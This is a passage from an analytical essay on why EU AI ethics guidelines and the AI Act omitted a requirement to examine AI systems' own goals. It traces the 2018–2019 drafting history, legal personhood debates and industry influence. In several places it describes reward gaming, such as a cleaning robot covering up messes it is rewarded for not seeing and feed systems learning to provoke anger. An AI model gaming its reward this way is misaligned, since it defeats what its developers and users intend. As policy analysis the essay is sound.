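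*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, published in January 2026 by Kolt, O'Keefe and a larger group of researchers, combined these strands. It proposes that AI systems should comply with the law, that methods of legal interpretation could help them apply unclear instructions, and that legal concepts could serve as a blueprint for making them trustworthy. Engineers might then train systems to meet a duty of loyalty and test whether they do. Testing remains the hard part, because a court can question a broker about her motives and examine her bank account, and those methods don't carry over easily to an AI system.

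### Was the choice habit or a reasoned refusal?

Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, separates three legal positions that people often confuse. Something can be a legal person with its own rights and duties, such as a company. It can be an agent that makes binding arrangements for others without being a legal person, as enslaved people did in Roman commerce, although the law treated them as things. It can also be a source of responsibility for somebody else, like an animal, a child or an employee. A legislator can refuse to make something a legal person and still treat it as an agent or a source of responsibility.

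The reasons against electronic personality can be sorted the same way, by whether they also count against a duty on developers to examine a system's goals.

| Reason for rejecting electronic personality | Who gave it | Does it also count against a goal requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers could escape liability | Signatories of the 2018 letter | No, since the duty would fall on the manufacturer |
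| Robots would acquire human rights | Signatories of the 2018 letter | No |
| Robots own nothing to pay with | Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies | No |
| Harm can be traced to existing people and companies | Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies | No, since this settles who pays and not what they should test |
| People overestimate what robots can do | Signatories of the 2018 letter | Partly, although even simple robots can learn the wrong goal |
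| "Autonomous decisions" are hard to define | RENFORCE Blog | Partly, since a system's goals are hard to define too |

These arguments were reasons for refusing robots legal personality. None of them shows that the EU considered a test of a robot's dispositions and decided against it. The idea of such a test may have been dropped along with legal personality because the Parliament had presented the two together. After April 2018, anyone who spoke of a robot's own goals risked sounding like a supporter of robot rights.

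There are also signs that habit played a part. The Parliament Magazine reported one response to the Parliament's request, which was that EU legislation on robots already existed, including the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive. This suggests that robots were being seen as another case of something the law already covered.

A third factor is that the EU and its member states controlled different areas of law. The liability experts noted that the EU had harmonised only producers' liability for defective products, and that member states set nearly all other liability rules. Member states also largely control the law on agency, animals and criminal intent. The Commission could therefore propose another product law much more easily than a common European rule on disloyal agents. Like the treaty powers, this division constrained the legislators of the AI Act but not the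 drafters of the 2019 guidelines.

Lawyers therefore did have concepts for an agent with aims of its own, so the simplest legal explanation, that they had none, is wrong. A narrower one is still possible: those concepts belonged to branches of law that the EU's AI policy did not draw on, and the one prominent attempt to bring them in turned into a dispute about whether robots could be persons.

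## Did the European drafters know about goal alignment when they left it out?

The drafters knew about goal alignment, the problem of making an AI system work towards what people want. In their December 2018 draft, they warned that a machine that redesigned itself might not keep the values its designers had given it. But they treated this as a danger from very advanced AI, and many members considered that danger unrealistic. In April 2019 they reduced the warning to a short paragraph and a footnote, and neither version turned the warning into a requirement.

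### Note 20 of the draft

The draft has a section on "critical concerns", separate from its ten requirements. It covers identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human beings, governments that score their citizens, autonomous weapons, and potential longer-term concerns. The High-Level Expert Group on AI admitted that its members had not agreed on how serious these concerns were, and repeated this for the longer-term concerns, which it called "highly controversial".

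The passage on longer-term concerns begins with the claim that all current AI is limited to particular domains and needs engineers to specify its targets precisely. It then names three possible developments: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (machines that form their own moral judgements and act on them), and an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system not limited to particular domains) that improves itself without supervision.

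The experts thought these developments might be very unlikely but could do very great harm, and they wanted research to reduce the uncertainty. Their concern was reasonable, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is, on average, as bad as 100 certain deaths. But they could not have done this calculation for their own examples, because their long-term risks also included "black swans", events so rare that nobody can calculate their probability.

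According to Note 20, the danger of a self-improving AGI is that it might lose its alignment with human values because "goal-permanence and value alignment would not be assured". Goal permanence means a system keeps the same goals when it changes itself. For example, a future hospital cleaning robot might rewrite its own software to work faster and slightly change its goal in the process. After a hundred revisions, its goal might have little to do with cleaning.

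In this note, the experts assumed that the designers had carefully built human values into the system and that problems would start only when the system changed itself. The robot that pushes dirt under a cabinet does not fit this description, because it cannot redesign itself and has pursued the wrong result since its training. The experts also wrote that their warning did not yet apply to current systems. They therefore left out specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, which were both already possible in 2018.

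In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues had already described such failures, including a cleaning robot that might cover up messes because it was rewarded when it saw none. Some of these researchers worked at Google, which had a representative in the expert group. That does not prove that anyone in the group had read the paper, but the idea was available outside the literature on superintelligence.

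The draft mentions value alignment only in note 20, whereas the Asilomar participants had kept it apart from their longer-term issues.

### What changed by April 2019

| | Draft of December 2018 | Final text of April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the passage | In the first chapter, before the requirements | In a closing part on opportunities and concerns, after the requirements |
| Current AI | Engineers precisely specify its targets | The same |
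| Examples of long-term concerns | In the main text, each explained in a note | Only in note 76, without explanation |
| Goal permanence and value alignment | Note 20 | Gone, along with note 20 |
| How likely the examples are | Perhaps very unlikely | Many believe them "to be unrealistic" |
| What should happen | Research to reduce the uncertainty | Regular reassessment |

The claim about engineers remained in the text after more than 500 comments and a thorough revision. If it were true, current AI would not need a goal requirement, because every system would have exactly the goal that somebody had specified. A drafter who believed it could know all about alignment and still see nothing for today's developers to do. The claim therefore explains the omission better than the deletion of note 20, which had never imposed a duty on anyone.

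### Red lines and long-term risks

Much of the public information about the revision comes from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented the European University Association in the group. Klöver and Fanta interviewed him and other members for *No red lines*, an article that the non-governmental organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English.

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer at the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed to rule out scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by face recognition, AI systems that operate in disguise, and research on autonomous weapons. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry representatives then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the document, and the word "non-negotiable" was also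 removed.

Hegemann (2019) mentions further red lines in *Eine Frage der Ethik*, an article in the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. Nobody should create artificial consciousness, and no system should make ethical decisions without human control. Experts should also always be able to follow how an AI system reached its decision.

None of these red lines would have required developers to find out what goal a system pursues. A ban on citizen scoring, for example, stops a government from pursuing its own purpose, even if the system does exactly what the government wants. The rule on ethical decisions comes closer, but its main example was a weapon that decides whether to kill someone. A cleaning robot that hid dirt instead of removing it could still comply with every red line. The dispute about red lines is therefore good evidence of industry's influence on the guidelines but poor evidence about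 the missing goal requirement.

Metzinger's complaint about long-term risks is more relevant. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) quotes an op-ed in which Metzinger called the guidelines' legal foundation in European fundamental values "excellent" and their principles at least acceptable, but wrote that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". Metzinger evidently did not think the legal foundation had crowded out the long-term risks.

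Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had worked with Metzinger on passages for the guidelines near the end of the process, but the group did not use them. He shares Metzinger's disappointment. He does not say what the passages were about, but long-term risk is a reasonable guess because he had written a book on the dangers of future technologies.

Metzinger was a disappointed member, and his account may be one-sided. But in the op-ed, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints in part, he calls the guidelines the best text in the world on the subject, as well as a compromise he is not proud of. He still defended the basic European idea two years later in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021).

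In the same op-ed he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only human beings can be trustworthy. He feared that a company or government with bad intentions could use good, robust AI to behave badly more effectively. So for the AI of his own time, even the best-known defender of the long-term passage worried mainly about the purposes of the people using it.

He took the same view a year later, when he and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, criticised the Commission's white paper on AI in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that the Commission had ignored autonomous weapons, had divided AI too crudely into high and low risk, and had used the group's few ethicists as a fig leaf. They considered assessment before sale the white paper's strongest proposal, and did not object that it would leave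 out a system's own goals.

### The case for cutting the passage

Klöver and Fanta report that the most serious resistance to the passage on long-term concerns came from the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who reportedly threatened to leave the group if it stayed in the document. The article quotes neither of them, so their reasons have to be inferred.

There were good reasons to object. Metzinger himself conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely. The guidelines were meant to help developers with the systems they were building, and a company that sells credit scores can do nothing useful about artificial consciousness. Speculation about conscious machines could also have made the rest of the document easier to ridicule.

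The examples may have discredited one another by association. In note 18 the experts wrote that conscious AI systems might one day need "specific rights", eight months after newspapers had reported the open letter against electronic persons. A reader who had no patience with robot rights would have found value alignment two notes later, under the same heading. Dignum later helped to present a World Economic Forum paper on value alignment, so in 2018 she may have objected less to the idea than to the examples listed with it.

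Some of the pressure for a more optimistic text came from outside the group. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, warned in its response to the consultation that the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". It argued that a negative tone could put European students off careers in AI, and that Europe would have little influence on AI ethics unless it led in developing and using the technology. The German industry association Bitkom (2019) welcomed the final version and wanted it to become the basis for all companies that develop or use AI in Europe. Neither response is evidence that industry opposed a requirement about goals.

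### Did industry bargain it away?

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 experts from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM among the group's 52 members. Including lobby associations, industry had 26 members, half the group. Four members were experts in ethics, and ten came from organisations that work on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought the group was too dominated by industry.

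Pachl also pointed out that the group had no academic expert on data protection. Privacy still became a requirement, so a subject could get onto the list without a specialist among the members. The GDPR had made privacy familiar to everyone, including the companies, but no comparable law dealt with a system's own goals. This slightly favours the legal explanation.

In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) describe the bargaining in more detail. They call "trustworthy AI" an empty signifier, a term whose meaning stays open so that groups with different aims can support it. "Sustainability" is another example, since some of its supporters want energy-saving technology and others want people to use much less energy. Stamboliev and Christiaens read the guidelines as uniting lawyers, ethicists and industry behind one phrase, with industry's demands prevailing over the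 ethicists'.

Their account explains well why the red lines were dropped, since a ban leaves little room for interpretation, but it explains the omission of goal alignment less well. "Aligned with human values" is at least as vague as "trustworthy", and the Asilomar participants, some of them from companies, had agreed on such a principle. If vagueness makes agreement easier, a loosely worded goal requirement should have been easy to add.

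The two disputes also do not fit Stamboliev and Christiaens's division between ethics and industry, which they concede is blurred in practice. In the dispute over the red lines, an employee of Zalando worked alongside Metzinger. In the dispute over long-term risks, the members who reportedly threatened to leave were academics who worked on ethics. Floridi's willingness to advise Google does not show that he was speaking for the company.

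The need for consensus gave such a threat more force. The High-Level Expert Group on AI also had only two months between the end of the consultation on 1 February and the delivery of the final version. It had already interrupted its work on legal recommendations in November because it feared the guidelines would be late. Under that pressure, it was easier to shorten a passage that divided the members than to settle the argument. According to the German edition of the group's guidelines, *Ethik-Leitlinien für eine vertrauenswürdige KI*, members who signed supported the framework as a whole but not necessarily every statement in it.

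Members who found the long-term scenarios unrealistic used their bargaining position to get the passage about them shortened. But even if Metzinger had won every argument, the guidelines would have contained firm red lines and a longer warning about AGI, and still would not have required developers to examine the goals of ordinary systems. Published accounts by members and journalists do not mention anyone proposing such a requirement, although a proposal could have gone unreported.

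### The harms in the news

The expert group worked at a time when newspapers regularly reported on harm from software. Hegemann's article, published the same day as the guidelines, is typical. It mentions programs that preselect job applicants and decide who gets credit, China's plans for a social credit system, and a Google image program that had labelled Black people as gorillas. The requirements on non-discrimination, transparency, privacy and human oversight closely match these cases. Hegemann illustrates human oversight with a bank customer who can still speak to an employee after software has rejected her loan.

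No comparable story about a system with the wrong goal had reached the public. The robots that exploited flaws in their reward signals were mostly in simulations, and nobody was hurt. A group that started from reported harms would have had little reason to think of a goal requirement. For ordinary systems, this explains the omission better than disbelief in AGI does, because it does not depend on anyone's view of the distant future.

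It also fits the checklist. One question Hegemann quotes is whether developers have verified how their system reacts in unexpected situations and unfamiliar surroundings. A manufacturer that took this seriously might put dirt in the middle of a room and discover that its robot only follows walls. But the question is about reliability, and the manufacturer could answer it by showing that the robot does not crash or fall down the stairs.

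Still, one harm that did make the news involved a training objective. Social media companies train their systems to choose posts that hold people's attention, and such a system can learn that anger keeps people reading, even if nobody at the company intended that. The High-Level Expert Group on AI knew about this kind of harm. Its draft warned of "ideological polarization" under the principle of doing no harm, and of manipulative "nudging" under respect for human autonomy. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh blamed the same harm on the "rage- and division-driven business models" of companies like Facebook.

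In each case, the experts described either the effect on people or the company's purpose. That was reasonable, since the company chose the objective and earned money from it, but it left out what the system itself had learned to do. This is the best evidence that the experts lacked a heading for a system's own goals, because the harm was current and well known.

The harms are also hard to separate completely from the law. A hiring program that prefers men becomes a scandal partly because employers are not allowed to prefer men, and people can complain about a credit score partly because data protection law gives them somewhere to complain. The law therefore influenced which harms became visible, though people would have been appalled by the Google labels without it.

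### What the drafters' knowledge rules out

Note 20 shows that the experts knew the term "value alignment" and understood that a machine's goals could drift away from what its designers wanted. This refutes the strong version of the legal explanation, that the experts could think only in the categories of existing law and so a system's goals never occurred to them.

A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. None of the bodies of law that the experts drew on had a category for a system's own goals, so the experts may have grouped the subject with remote concerns, where it was easy to cut. The draft's five "critical concerns" allow a rough check of this, since some had a legal or official text behind them and others did not.

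| Concern in the December draft | Text cited for it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification without consent | Article 6 of the GDPR | The AI Act restricts some remote biometric identification |
| AI that passes for human | None | Part of the transparency requirement of 2019, and later a duty under the AI Act |
| Scoring of citizens | None, apart from general references to fundamental rights | The AI Act bans some forms of it |
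| Autonomous weapons | A European Parliament resolution of September 2018 | The AI Act exempts military systems |
| Longer-term concerns, including alignment | None | A paragraph and a footnote in 2019, and later a mention of alignment in a recital of the AI Act |

Five cases prove little, but they do not support a rule that only subjects with a precedent in earlier law became requirements. The draft cited no statute for the duty to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, yet this became a requirement within four months. The concern about weapons did not become a requirement, although an official resolution supported it. The disclosure duty had two other advantages, which were that the problem already existed and that a developer could solve it by displaying a notice.

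A goal requirement had neither advantage as long as the experts believed that engineers precisely specify a system's goals. That belief resembles product law, in which the maker decides what a product is for. But it is just as common among people without legal training, because in ordinary programming an engineer writes down what the program should do.
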